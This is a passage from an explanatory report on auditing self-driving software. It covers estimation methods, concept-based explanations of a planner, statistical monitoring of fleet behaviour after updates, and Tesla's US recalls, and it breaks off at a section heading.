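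The table compares four ways of estimating the policy's average penalty, giving the typical (root-mean-square) error of each over 50 repetitions, multiplied by 100. One used only the logs. The other three added probes, driven by a partly random policy in one, the policy under audit in another, and CAD's probe policy in the third.

| Logged drives | Extra runs | Logs only | Random probes | Policy under audit | CAD |
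|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.82 | 3.57 | 3.11 | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.80 | 3.41 | 2.87 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.82 | 3.14 | 2.34 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.83 | 2.85 | 1.88 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3.86 | 2.51 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.77 | 3.00 | 2.07 | 1.13 |
| 500 | 100 | 4.03 | 2.88 | 1.55 | 1.72 |

Increasing the logs from 500 to 2,000 drives of the same kind reduced the logs-only error by about 6%, whereas 50 chosen probes reduced it by about 70%. Two other established methods that used only the logs became numerically unstable, with errors hundreds of times larger.

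CAD's advantage over running the policy under audit was clear with 10 to 50 extra runs and had vanished by 200. With 500 logged drives, running the policy itself gave a slightly lower error, although the difference is within the range of chance. Choosing probes therefore helps when runs are scarce, which they usually aren't in a simulator. Li and colleagues ran the policy once on every evaluation scenario to find the true penalty for comparison, and an auditor with the same simulator could do that too. The method would be most valuable on a test track, where every run takes time and money, but they have not tried it there, and a probe policy that steers towards rare situations would need its own safety precautions.

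An accurate estimate of the average penalty can still miss a decline in one kind of driving, and Li and colleagues leave estimating the worst outcomes to future work. CAD also sorts situations into 40 overlapping groups and actions into 25. If a group mixes harmless situations with dangerous ones, more runs may not remove the resulting error.

### Tying a planner's decision to named concepts

A test run shows that a car stopped, but not why, and a car that stopped for the wrong reason may not stop next time. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find the reason, called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional. Nature published a later version of the paper in September 2026.

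The planner they started with takes a list of detected objects from the perception system and generates a set of possible paths. It scores each path by how closely it resembles human driving, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. In symbols, the score of a path τ is

r = R(E(h, τ))

where h is the network's summary of the scene, E combines that summary with the path, and R is the final layer, which turns the result into a score. CW-Net replaces R with two new parts:

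r′ = R′(C(E(h, τ)))

C is a classifier that assigns a probability to each named concept in a list, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". R′ computes the score from these probabilities alone. Kenny and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained the new parts on two tasks at once: labelling scenes correctly and choosing the same paths as the original planner. In closed-loop simulation, the driving results differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure.

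CW-Net then ran in a real car on a closed course or private lot, with an experienced safety driver, and corrected the driver's understanding in three reported situations.

- The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up area, and the driver blamed the area. The display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car further from some parked vehicles, the probability fell and the car set off.
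- The car braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The concept that peaked was "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there. The researchers took the cone away, and the car braked at the same place again.
- The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and began engaging the system at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. Separate rule-based systems had stopped the car.

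The cyclist case matters most for an audit because the car would have passed any test that recorded only whether it stopped. If an update had loosened the rule-based systems, the car could have crashed in those same tests, even with the learned planner unchanged.

Kenny and colleagues then showed 120 online participants simulated versions of the three situations. One group saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones. Participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's initial, mistaken explanation. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference. This measures whether people reject a wrong explanation, not whether they can predict what the car will do next. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes later online studies, based on driving in Las Vegas, in which the explanations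 improved participants' predictions.

The track results are harder to generalise. Kenny and colleagues selected the three situations because the explanations had helped, so they don't show how often an explanation would mislead a driver. None of the studies measured whether the explanations prevent crashes.

### Whether the explanation is the real reason

A language model can give a plausible reason for braking that had nothing to do with the decision. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the work, Tomov (2026) contrasts such explanations with CW-Net's, which he calls "causally faithful" because the final decision uses only the concepts. This is a real advantage, since changes in the concept outputs can change the path scores and nothing else reaches the final layer.

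But an output labelled "close to cyclist" doesn't necessarily measure closeness to a cyclist. In the 2024 tests, the classifier found 77% of the true instances of a concept on average, but only 23% of its positive answers were correct. The final layer also needs enough information to reproduce the original planner's choices. If that includes the distance to the kerb and no concept covers it, training can encode the distance as small differences in another concept's output. The near-identical driving despite such inaccurate labelling suggests that the outputs may carry more information than their names imply, but doesn't prove it.

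In the phantom vehicle case, Kenny and colleagues conclude that the planner matched the scene to training examples of stopped vehicles. Removing the cone ruled it out as the cause but did not show what the cause was. They acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why it detects a concept. For the parked cars, they used a variant of the design, so that result may not carry over to the standard one.

An auditor should therefore treat a concept as a hypothesis and test it by changing the scene, as the researchers did with the cone. The auditor must also check which planner the customer's car runs. CW-Net's explanations apply to the planner with the new layers, so if the developer ships the original planner, the explanations describe a close imitation of the one in the car.

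### Comparing explanations between versions

Concept outputs could help an auditor find behavioural drift before it causes a visible failure. Suppose the old and new versions both stop for a pedestrian in every test, but the output for the concept "approaching pedestrian" rises a second later in the new version. That would be a reason to run harder pedestrian tests, even though the two versions have the same pass rate.

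The classifier depends on the network's internal features, which retraining alters. If the auditor keeps the old classifier, its outputs may shift because the features have changed meaning, as could also happen with *Lao Siji*'s frozen branches. If the developer trains a new classifier for each version, the shift may come from the classifier itself. Either way, the auditor would first have to measure each version's labelling errors on the same labelled scenes. A modest change in how often a concept appears would be hard to interpret when only 23% of positive answers are correct.

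Kenny and colleagues compared the readings for "approaching stopped vehicle" with and without the traffic cone. They did not compare a planner before and after retraining, so whether the method can detect drift is untested. It would detect only changes that affect the listed concepts. If the list omitted "pedestrian waiting at the kerb", a change in how the car treats such pedestrians might appear under another concept or not at all.

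### What each kind of access allows

With logs alone, an auditor can count collisions, hard braking and takeovers for the version that produced the logs. Estimating these counts for a candidate version requires more than the logs, because the weights used in the estimate depend on what the candidate would do. CAD assumes that the auditor knows how likely the candidate is to take each action in every situation. Shadow-mode recordings supply the candidate's choices in the logged situations, but the developer decides which recordings to save, so the auditor also needs to know the rule for saving them.

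Access to a simulator that runs the candidate lets the auditor choose the situations and see the consequences of the candidate's actions. The developer can keep the weights secret by supplying the candidate as a sealed program, and the auditor can still remove a cone, move a parked car or delay a pedestrian by half a second, then repeat the run. The results are only as reliable as the simulator, which must also produce realistic camera images if the candidate is an end-to-end model. If the developer also supplies the simulator, the auditor needs some real recordings to check the simulator against.

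With the model weights, the auditor can examine the steps between input and output. The auditor needs this access to attach a concept classifier, and also needs labelled scenes to train it on. The auditor can also force a concept's output to zero and see whether the car still brakes, which tests the explanation more directly than changing the scene does. Without a way to run the model, the weights would reveal little about its driving, but they would let the auditor confirm that the version under test is identical to the one installed on customers' cars, which neither driving logs nor a sealed program can establish.

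## Detecting changed behaviour across a fleet in use

Tests before release can cover only the situations that someone thought of and that a simulator or test track could reproduce, so customers' cars will encounter situations that were never tested. After release, changes in the policy's behaviour are hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary variation in traffic, weather and drivers.

European regulators increasingly rely on this later stage. In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) analyses Regulation 2022/1426, the first European type-approval framework for automated driving systems. He argues that the regulation leaves uncertainties unresolved at approval and relies instead on adjusting both the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market. In his view, this makes the public subjects of a real-world experiment.

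### Two programmes for monitoring fleets

The EU-funded research project CERTAIN is studying how such monitoring should work. *CERTAIN Project*, by the testing company Applus+ IDIADA, which coordinates the project, lists 25 partners, a budget of €14 million and a term from June 2025 to May 2028. The funding call, CORDIS's *Scenario-based safety assurance of CCAM and related HMI*, asked for indicators of how safe deployed systems remain in real traffic, measures of how reliable the monitoring data are, and requirements for sharing data with authorities. (CCAM stands for connected, cooperative and automated mobility.) The project's monitoring also covers how over-the-air updates are handled, according to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *Continuous safety assurance framework for connected, cooperative and automated vehicles* (2026).

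The data are meant to come from cars in normal operation. FAME's *In-service monitoring* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, defines the practice as using both the manufacturer's data and data from other sources. The other sources matter because a car that failed to detect a cyclist can't log how closely it passed them.

The CERTAIN project has not yet shown that its monitoring can catch a bad update. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) called safety assessment of cars in use "conceptual, not yet operational". The project was then still preparing a report with a governance proposal and first ideas for including such checks in periodic vehicle inspections. I-SENSE (2026), a research group in the project, reports that by June CERTAIN had finished its first year, had 12 use cases, and was moving from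 defining its method to demonstrating it. I-SENSE's *CERTAIN* adds that partners will check prototype monitoring tools using both road tests and simulation.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, recommends in a best practice for driverless vehicles that developers use data from deployed vehicles to check their initial assumptions about risk and make prompt improvements if problems appear (AVSC, 2023). The document leaves much to each company. The consortium's director told AutoVision News that "continuous" monitoring means periodic monitoring at intervals the company chooses, and that the company also decides which vehicles to include.

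In the same article, Philip Koopman, who wrote the original proposal for the autonomous-vehicle safety standard UL 4600, welcomed the best practice but noted that it emphasises changes in the environment. It is therefore better suited to input drift than to a policy that starts driving differently on unchanged roads.

### Changes in what the cars encounter

Input detectors compare recent driving with a reference period. One simple way is to compare how often each kind of situation occurs. If p is a situation's share of driving now and q its share in the reference period, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

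D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

D is zero when the two periods match. If a fleet did 30% of its driving in the dark during the reference period and 45% in November, D is about 0.05. D is infinite if a situation occurs now but never occurred during the reference period. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each period with the average of the two. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* lists both measures among the ways to detect changes in data.

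An out-of-distribution score judges a single situation instead. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance d, where

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is a list of measurements describing the scene, μ is their average in the reference data, and the matrix Σ records how much each one varies and how they vary together. A speed of 100 km/h is ordinary, and so is a five-metre gap in a traffic jam, but a five-metre gap at 100 km/h gets a high score because the two rarely occur together.

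*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes between single inputs and aggregate shifts, which implies that a fleet needs a detector for each. The first snowfall in a region would give many high individual scores. If the number of rainy drives doubled, there might be no high scores because each rainy drive would look familiar, and only comparing the share of rainy drives over time would reveal the change.

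The situations a fleet meets can change measurably within a few days. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) applied a classifier two-sample test to road-test data from an industrial driverless system, sorted into 13 categories of situation such as yielding, cut-ins and jaywalking. The test trains a model to guess which of two data sets a scene came from. If the model beats chance on scenes it hasn't seen, the data sets differ. The test found moderate differences between three days of driving. Applying the first day's performance estimate unchanged to the second and third days gave errors of 4.21% and 6.49%. So an auditor who saw a 5% change after an update could not attribute it to the update without first correcting for the mix of situations.

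The researchers also compared regions, using the same software version and collection period, and found larger differences than between weeks. When an update reaches one country first, comparing cars there with cars elsewhere is therefore a poor way to judge the update's effect.

With so much ordinary variation, a sensitive detector would raise constant alarms. To avoid this, *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) runs three tests, for a change in the average, a change in the shape of individual measurements, and a change in how measurements vary together. It raises an alarm only when all three detect a change, so it misses more real changes. If each test caught 80% of real shifts, independently of the others, the combination would catch only 51%.

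Input detectors can also miss behavioural drift. If an update makes the car brake later for the same pedestrians on the same streets, the inputs may barely change. Detectors can also signal a change in traffic when only the driving has changed, because a car partly determines what it encounters. A version that follows more closely will record more brake lights at short range even in the same traffic. And if the detector uses the driving network's own internal features, retraining alone can shift those features and set off an alarm. An auditor can avoid this last problem by describing the scenes with a separate model that stays fixed across updates.

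### Changes in what the cars do

A more direct approach is to compare what two versions do in matched situations, such as how much of a gap they leave behind another car on a dry motorway, how far they exceed the speed limit on a given street, or where they stop at a particular junction.

Small changes can show up quickly. Suppose the following gap averages 1.8 seconds and varies between encounters with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. With 1,000 independent encounters for each version, the standard error of the difference is

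0.4 × √(2 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018 seconds

An update that shortened the gap by 0.05 seconds, or about 1.4 metres at 100 km/h, would be detectable at nearly three standard errors. A large fleet could collect that many encounters in a day. The encounters need to come from many cars and trips, though, because a thousand readings from one long traffic jam contain much less information.

Real systems seem consistent enough for this to work. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) reports tests of five cars with assisted lane changes on open roads in live traffic. Each system moved in much the same way every time, which made its lane changes easy to identify. One system took about 5 seconds per lane change when it found enough space, while the others needed 7 seconds or more. If an update shortened a car's lane changes from 7 seconds towards 5, a monitor should detect the difference after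 a few lane changes. However, the experiment compared different systems and did not follow any one system through an update.

The best comparison is between cars running the old version and cars running the new one on the same days and roads. A gradual release makes this possible, especially if the developer chooses at random which cars get the update first. If owners volunteer for early access, the first cars updated may have keener drivers who use the system in harder places.

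The auditor should match situations on things the car did not influence, such as the location, the time of day and the traffic-light phase. Matching on the car's own speed can hide a change. If the new version approaches junctions faster, comparing only approaches made at 40 km/h would leave out that difference.

A monitor's results also depend on what it counts. FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* describes tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle research organisation, of three cars whose software reads and displays speed limits. The worst car was right over 91.3% of the distance driven but at only 74.3% of the places where the limit changed. The first figure was higher because it included long stretches with a constant limit. A monitor that averages speeding over every kilometre would similarly understate the problem with a car that regularly enters villages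 too fast.

Action detectors have two weaknesses that more data can't fix. They measure only what somebody chose to measure, and they can miss slow drift if they compare each version only with the one before it. For example, a car might leave cyclists slightly less room after every update. To catch such drift, the auditor also needs a fixed reference, such as an archived early version or a sample of human driving.

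TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting* recommends collecting human baselines in comparable scenarios and places. A second AVSC best practice (2023) also outlines how to compare driverless cars' behaviour on the road with human drivers' behaviour.

A difference in behaviour is also not necessarily a deterioration. Simulation can help engineers find and interpret such differences. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses a simulator to find conditions in which two versions of a driving system behave differently, then summarises those conditions as readable rules. In one example, the updated system did moderately better on average under the conditions in the rule. Engineers can use such a rule to decide where to look, then use fleet data to measure how often customers' cars meet those conditions.

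### Changes in how often something goes wrong

The remaining option is to count bad outcomes, which gives a quick answer when they are common. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested the open-source system Autoware.Universe among background traffic on a route at the Mcity test site. The system crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver, assuming a human rate of 3 crashes per million miles. That is about one crash every 330 miles. A commercial fleet should crash far less often, so a monitor has to accumulate weak evidence over a long time.

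The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is a standard way to do this. It keeps a running score S and updates it after each period, such as a day:

S = max(0, previous S + n · ln(r₁/r₀) − (r₁ − r₀) · distance)

Here n is the number of events that day, r₀ is the normal rate per kilometre, and r₁ is a worsened rate that the monitor should detect. Each day, the monitor adds the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of that day's count under r₁ and its probability under r₀, assuming that events occur independently at a constant rate. Each event raises the score S, and distance without events lowers it. The floor at zero prevents a long period with few events from lowering the score so far that it hides a later problem. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold.

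Suppose a fleet drives one million kilometres a day, its crash rate rises from a normal 2 per million kilometres to 3, and the alarm threshold is 5. Both rates are assumptions, although the first is close to the human rate above, which converts to 1.9 per million kilometres. The distance is realistic for one large European fleet. Tesla claimed in September 2026 that its European customers drove more than a million kilometres a day with FSD engaged, according to the French technology site Clubic.

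Each crash then adds ln(3/2), or about 0.405, and each day subtracts 1. At the normal rate the score tends to fall by 0.19 a day and stays near zero. If the rate rises to 3, it tends to climb by

3 × 0.405 − 1 ≈ 0.216 a day

and reaches 5 after about 5 / 0.216, or 23 days. This is an approximation, and luck could easily move the alarm by two weeks in either direction.

If only 5% of the fleet has the update, those cars drive 50,000 kilometres a day, and the same calculation gives about 460 days. The monitor must also count them separately. If they were pooled with the rest of the fleet, the overall rate would rise only from 2 to 2.05, and the score would still tend to fall. Detecting the problem therefore requires an accurate record of which version each car has.

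In both cases, the update causes about 23 additional crashes before the alarm, because the alarm requires about 23 million kilometres of driving at the worsened rate. Releasing an update gradually spreads the harm over a longer period, but it reduces the total only if some faster detector raises an alarm first.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but delay real ones. With a threshold of 5 and daily checks, false alarms come at least 148 days apart on average (e⁵, a classical lower bound), if the assumed normal rate is right. Running 20 such tests on different kinds of event could cut this minimum to about a week. The normal rate is also uncertain. If the old version's true rate was 2.4 rather than 2, the score would barely fall on average, and the monitor would probably sound an alarm within a few months even though nothing had changed.

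The test works best when the kind of change is known in advance. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applied three versions of it to errors in predicting how traffic would move. The quickest detected a change after 3 samples, and the others, which had less information about the distributions of errors, took 5 and 8. *CUSP* (2026), which warns of hazards in off-road navigation, does not assume a model of the change. It sets the alarm threshold from records of normal driving at the same site, and the paper does not claim the test's classical guarantees. A fleet monitor could set its threshold the same way, using a year of data from a version known to behave well.

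### Why deaths and serious injuries come too late

The most serious outcomes are the least useful for judging a release because they are rare. If events occur at a true rate of r per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet drives n kilometres without an event, the upper 95% bound on its rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

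If human drivers cause 5 deaths per billion kilometres, the fleet would have to drive 600 million kilometres without a death to show with 95% confidence that a release is no worse. At a million kilometres a day, that takes 600 days. If the developer replaces the release after two months, the fleet has driven only about 60 million kilometres with it. Even with no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is then 50 per billion kilometres, ten times the assumed human rate.

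The table shows the cumulative-sum calculation for a 50% increase in each of four kinds of event, again with an alarm at 5 and a fleet that drives a million kilometres a day. All the normal rates are assumptions.

| Event | Normal rate per million km | Time to alarm, whole fleet updated | Time to alarm, 5% updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 200 | 6 hours | 5 days |
| Any crash | 2 | 23 days | 460 days |
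| Serious injury | 0.05 | 2.5 years | 51 years |
| Death | 0.005 | 25 years | 500 years |

Adding up several releases gives more kilometres, and the total can show that the developer's cars were acceptably safe on average over a year. This applies to the latest version only if the rate stayed the same through every update, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that many statistical models of driving safety assume a constant failure rate per mile, an assumption that software updates or a changing environment can invalidate.

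### Whether minor events can stand in for crashes

The usual solution is to count events that are more frequent than crashes, such as hard braking, near misses or moments when a collision was only a second or two away. If these events have the same causes as crashes, a rise in them gives an early warning. Koopman told AutoVision News that data showing too many near misses across a fleet would prompt an engineering change.

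Whether such proxies track crashes is disputed, and the disagreement comes down to the second term in

crash rate = rate of close calls × share of close calls that end in a crash

Counting close calls doesn't measure how many of them end in a crash. Suppose the old version has 1,000 close calls per million kilometres, and one in 500 ends in a crash. An update makes the car smoother in easy traffic but slower to react in an emergency, so close calls fall to 700 but one in 200 now ends in a crash. The close-call count improves by 30%, while crashes rise from 2 to 3.5 per million kilometres.

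Hard braking is an especially awkward proxy because it is also how a car avoids a crash. In Ren and colleagues' simulated pedestrian scene, a detector with a threshold of 3 metres per second squared would have flagged the retrained version, which almost stopped, but not the version that hit the pedestrian. Counting a car's own hard braking also misses when it makes surrounding vehicles slow down, as assisted lane changes commonly did in the open-road tests.

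Ordinary variation can also cause false alarms when a monitor looks for small changes. For example, a monitor might be tuned to detect a 10% rise in hard braking from 200 events per million kilometres. If the mix of traffic alone raised the rate by 6.5% and the rise persisted, the monitor would sound an alarm after about 17 days, even though the update had not caused the rise. A 6.5% change is about the size of the larger error in the three-day comparison of driverless test data. Correcting for the situations the cars met, or comparing the two versions on the same days, should prevent many of these false alarms.

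Proxies such as close calls are easier to defend as a reason to investigate than as proof of safety. A sudden rise in close calls is worth investigating if there is a good chance that it has a cause worth finding, and engineers can look at the recordings to see what it was. A developer who cites fewer close calls as evidence of fewer deaths needs the number of deaths per close call to stay roughly constant from one version to the next. The developer could check this by comparing many past releases of the same system to see whether those with more close calls also had more crashes. This would need to be done before training the policy to reduce the proxy, because a policy trained to avoid hard braking may brake less in emergencies.

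### Why takeover rates mislead

Takeovers are useful to count because they are frequent and each one reflects a person's judgement that something was wrong. But the takeover rate depends on the driver as much as on the car, and takeovers also have the faults described earlier for training labels, such as arriving late or being unnecessary.

Suppose a car drives poorly 10 times in every 1,000 kilometres, and its driver takes over 8 of those times. A year later, an update has made the driving worse, so the car drives poorly 12 times over the same distance. The driver now trusts the system more and watches it less closely, so takes over only 6 times. The number of uncorrected cases has tripled, from 2 to 6, even though the takeover rate has fallen by a quarter.

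Drivers also choose where to use the system, so the overall takeover rate can fall even when the system gets worse. Suppose they take over once per 1,000 kilometres on motorways and 10 times per 1,000 kilometres in cities, and drive half their distance on each. The overall rate is 5.5. An update then raises both rates by 20%, and drivers respond by doing 80% of their distance with the system on motorways. The overall rate falls to about 3.4. Comparing rates separately for motorways and cities would reveal the decline, unless drivers also avoid the most difficult streets within each city.

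Drivers' choice of when to engage the system also affects crash comparisons. Tesla claims that its European drivers had 4.1 times fewer accidents with FSD than when driving manually, over 100 million kilometres in five countries between April and August 2026. Clubic notes that no independent body has audited the data. Even if the count is accurate, drivers may drive manually in the places where crashes are most likely. The comparison combines all five months, so it also can't isolate the effect of one release.

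Professional safety operators are more consistent than customers, but the company's instructions can change how readily they intervene. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* lists an analysis of disengagements reported to California's motor vehicle department (a disengagement is the end of automated driving, often through a takeover). The analysis concluded from a decline in disengagements that the vehicles were becoming more reliable. The decline is consistent with greater reliability, but easier routes or operators who waited longer to intervene would also produce it.

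An auditor can learn more from takeovers by examining the situations in which they occur. *DRARL* (2025) trains a model on a driving policy's past data to predict how a scene will develop. If the model gives what happened a very low probability, the method classes the moment as outside past experience. After an update, this check could help an auditor work out why takeovers had increased. More takeovers in unfamiliar scenes would suggest that the roads had changed, while more in familiar scenes would point to the new version or to the drivers.

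To tell those last two apart, the auditor needs a measure of how well drivers are supervising. Clubic reports that UN Regulation 171, which covers driver control assistance systems, requires a camera that monitors the driver and warnings that escalate if the driver is inattentive. A manufacturer could use this equipment to measure how often drivers look away and how long they take to respond to a hazard, and follow the same drivers from their first month to their second year. If their attention falls while the policy stays the same, the car and driver together have become less safe. The manufacturer would have to keep the measurement unchanged, because an update that makes the camera software more lenient would also reduce the number of warnings.

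## Tesla's recalls in the United States and what a software fix can show

Monitoring cars in use matters most where no authority examines an update before release, as in the United States. Manufacturers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards if it believes a vehicle has a safety defect. Tesla can therefore send a retrained policy to every compatible car in the country without first showing the agency any tests.

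A defect case usually starts with owner complaints or crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. The agency opens a preliminary evaluation and can upgrade it to an engineering analysis. According to Chakraborty (2026), it must take this second step before it can seek a recall. A manufacturer can also start a recall before that stage. The manufacturer then reports the defect and the remedy to NHTSA, writes to the owners and repairs the cars free of charge. If the agency later doubts the repair, it can open a recall query.

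The table lists five cases, with vehicle counts from Tesla's recall reports and NHTSA's investigation documents. FSD Beta was an earlier name for FSD. Autopilot is a simpler system that combines lane-keeping, which Tesla calls Autosteer, with cruise control that adapts to traffic.

| Start | Case | Vehicles | Stated problem | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Recall of FSD Beta | 53,822 | Rolling through all-way stops | Tesla disabled the feature |
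| February 2023 | Recall of FSD Beta | 362,758 | Possible traffic violations in four situations | Tesla issued an update |
| December 2023 | Recall of Autopilot | 2,031,220 | Too little to prevent misuse by drivers | Tesla issued an update; NHTSA opened a query in 2024 |
| October 2024 | Investigation of FSD | 2,410,002, later 3,203,754 | Failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver | Engineering analysis since March 2026; no known recall |
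| October 2025 | Investigation of FSD | 2,882,566 | Running red lights, driving on the wrong side | Preliminary evaluation; no known recall |

Tesla did not cite a breach of a federal standard in any of the three recall reports. The cases depend on whether the behaviour was unsafe, which leaves more room for disagreement than failing a test set by a standard would.

### A feature that Tesla could switch off

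In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some cars roll through all-way stops, junctions where every driver must stop. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for doing so. The driver had to have enabled the behaviour in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour, have good visibility, and detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. If any condition was not met, the car would stop completely.

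NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the feature, and Tesla decided to disable it the day after the second meeting. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Tesla calls the recall proactive on its support page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*.

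This remedy is about as easy to audit as a software remedy can be. Tesla identified the release that introduced the behaviour, the conditions that triggered it and the release that removed it, 2021.44.30.15. An inspector could find a quiet junction that met all the conditions and drive through it with each release. The remedy doesn't depend on how well the car detects people, because with the feature off, failing to detect a pedestrian can no longer lead to a rolling stop. *Vehicle may fail to stop at stop sign*, a page on a recall-tracking site, lists the completion rate as 100%.

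But a car that is no longer allowed to roll through stop signs might still fail to stop, because it doesn't see the sign or misjudges where to halt. The next FSD recall, one year later, again included entering junctions with stop signs without a complete stop, according to *Full self-driving software may cause crash*, another page on the same site. The public documents don't show whether this behaviour was left over from the old feature or was a separate fault.

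### A remedy described only as an improvement

Michigan Public (2023) reported that NHTSA found the problems behind the February 2023 recall through its own testing. In January the agency asked Tesla to file a recall over four situations. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes these as how the car drove through certain junctions on a "stale yellow" light, how long it appeared to stand still at some stop signs, how it adjusted its speed where the limit changes, and how it left a turn-only lane to continue straight.

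Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but decided on a voluntary recall "out of an abundance of caution". It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

Tesla did not report the cause of the defect. It promised that an update would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers", but gave no release number or measure of the improvement. The form had a question about how the remedy differed from the recalled software, and Tesla answered that the new release contained the improvements and earlier ones did not. An outsider cannot tell from this whether engineers changed a rule, a threshold or a network's weights.

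The recall-tracking site lists a completion rate of 96.5%, meaning that about 350,000 cars received the remedy. Finding out whether those cars now handle yellow lights differently requires a separate measurement.

Such a measurement takes more work than checking that a feature is off. Suppose an inspector drives each version through 200 approaches to a light that is about to turn red. The old version enters the junction too late six times and the new one twice. If the update had changed nothing, a result at least this favourable to the new version would still occur by chance about one time in seven. With 600 approaches each and the same failure rates, 18 failures against six, the probability falls to about one in 90. The inspector would also need other tests, because a version that brakes hard at every yellow light would pass this one.

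### When there is no feature to disable

The two FSD recalls came before version 12, which reached customers in early 2024 and which Tesla presents as its move to end-to-end driving on city streets. An end-to-end network could learn a rolling stop without anyone writing seven conditions for it. If many drivers in the training clips roll through quiet junctions, a network that imitates them may do the same, perhaps more readily at junctions that resemble those in the clips. The developer would then have no setting to disable, but could add a rule outside the network or retrain it, for example by removing those clips or penalising the behaviour.

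Retraining might reduce rolling stops from one in ten approaches to one in a thousand, or remove them at suburban junctions but not at rural ones. A later release could bring them back while fixing something else. A recall of an end-to-end policy would therefore need test results instead of the seven conditions, and Tesla would need to repeat the tests for later releases.

Tesla has long promoted the idea that its fleet learns from its drivers. Its three recall reports mention neither training data nor takeovers, so they give no independent evidence of how Tesla uses takeovers. Ren and colleagues' results don't settle this either, because they come from a different company's cars and a method that Tesla may not use.

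### Whether the Autopilot remedy worked

The Autopilot recall concerned how drivers supervised the system more than how the car drove. In August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer engaged. Tesla agreed to a recall in December 2023, again without accepting the agency's analysis. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) concedes that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances.

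The remedy had five parts:

- an option to engage Autopilot with one pull of the stalk instead of two, so that a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver engages the system
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention
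- larger and more prominent warnings on some models

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and at the same time opened a query into the remedy. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. In nine the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally overridden the steering while the cruise control stayed on. With the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA's test centre found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

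The one-pull option was off by default in cars that were already on the road when they received the update, and drivers could switch it on or off even while the car was moving. Tesla had also changed how sensitive the monitoring was just after engagement, so results from testing the remedy as first released might not apply to the version now in the cars. Koopman told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

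The warning test is direct evidence that one part of the remedy made no measurable difference when the camera couldn't see the driver. The 20 crashes are weaker evidence, because even a remedy that halved the crash rate would leave some crashes, and the tally doesn't include the distance driven. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with Autopilot in use and the weekly number of warnings, both separated into cars with and without the remedy.

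Comparing cars that have the remedy with cars that don't works only while both groups are large and similar. By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars had the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The remaining 24,000 or so are probably unusual, for example because they rarely connect to the internet, and would make a poor comparison group.

Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce aquaplaning crashes and high-speed collisions in turn lanes. If these crashes became rarer after December 2023, the separate updates could be the reason rather than the recall. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left these updates out of the recall, and what reduction in crashes it had expected and achieved with each. The query still appears to be open, with no published finding on whether the recall remedy worked.

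### Traffic violations after an earlier fix

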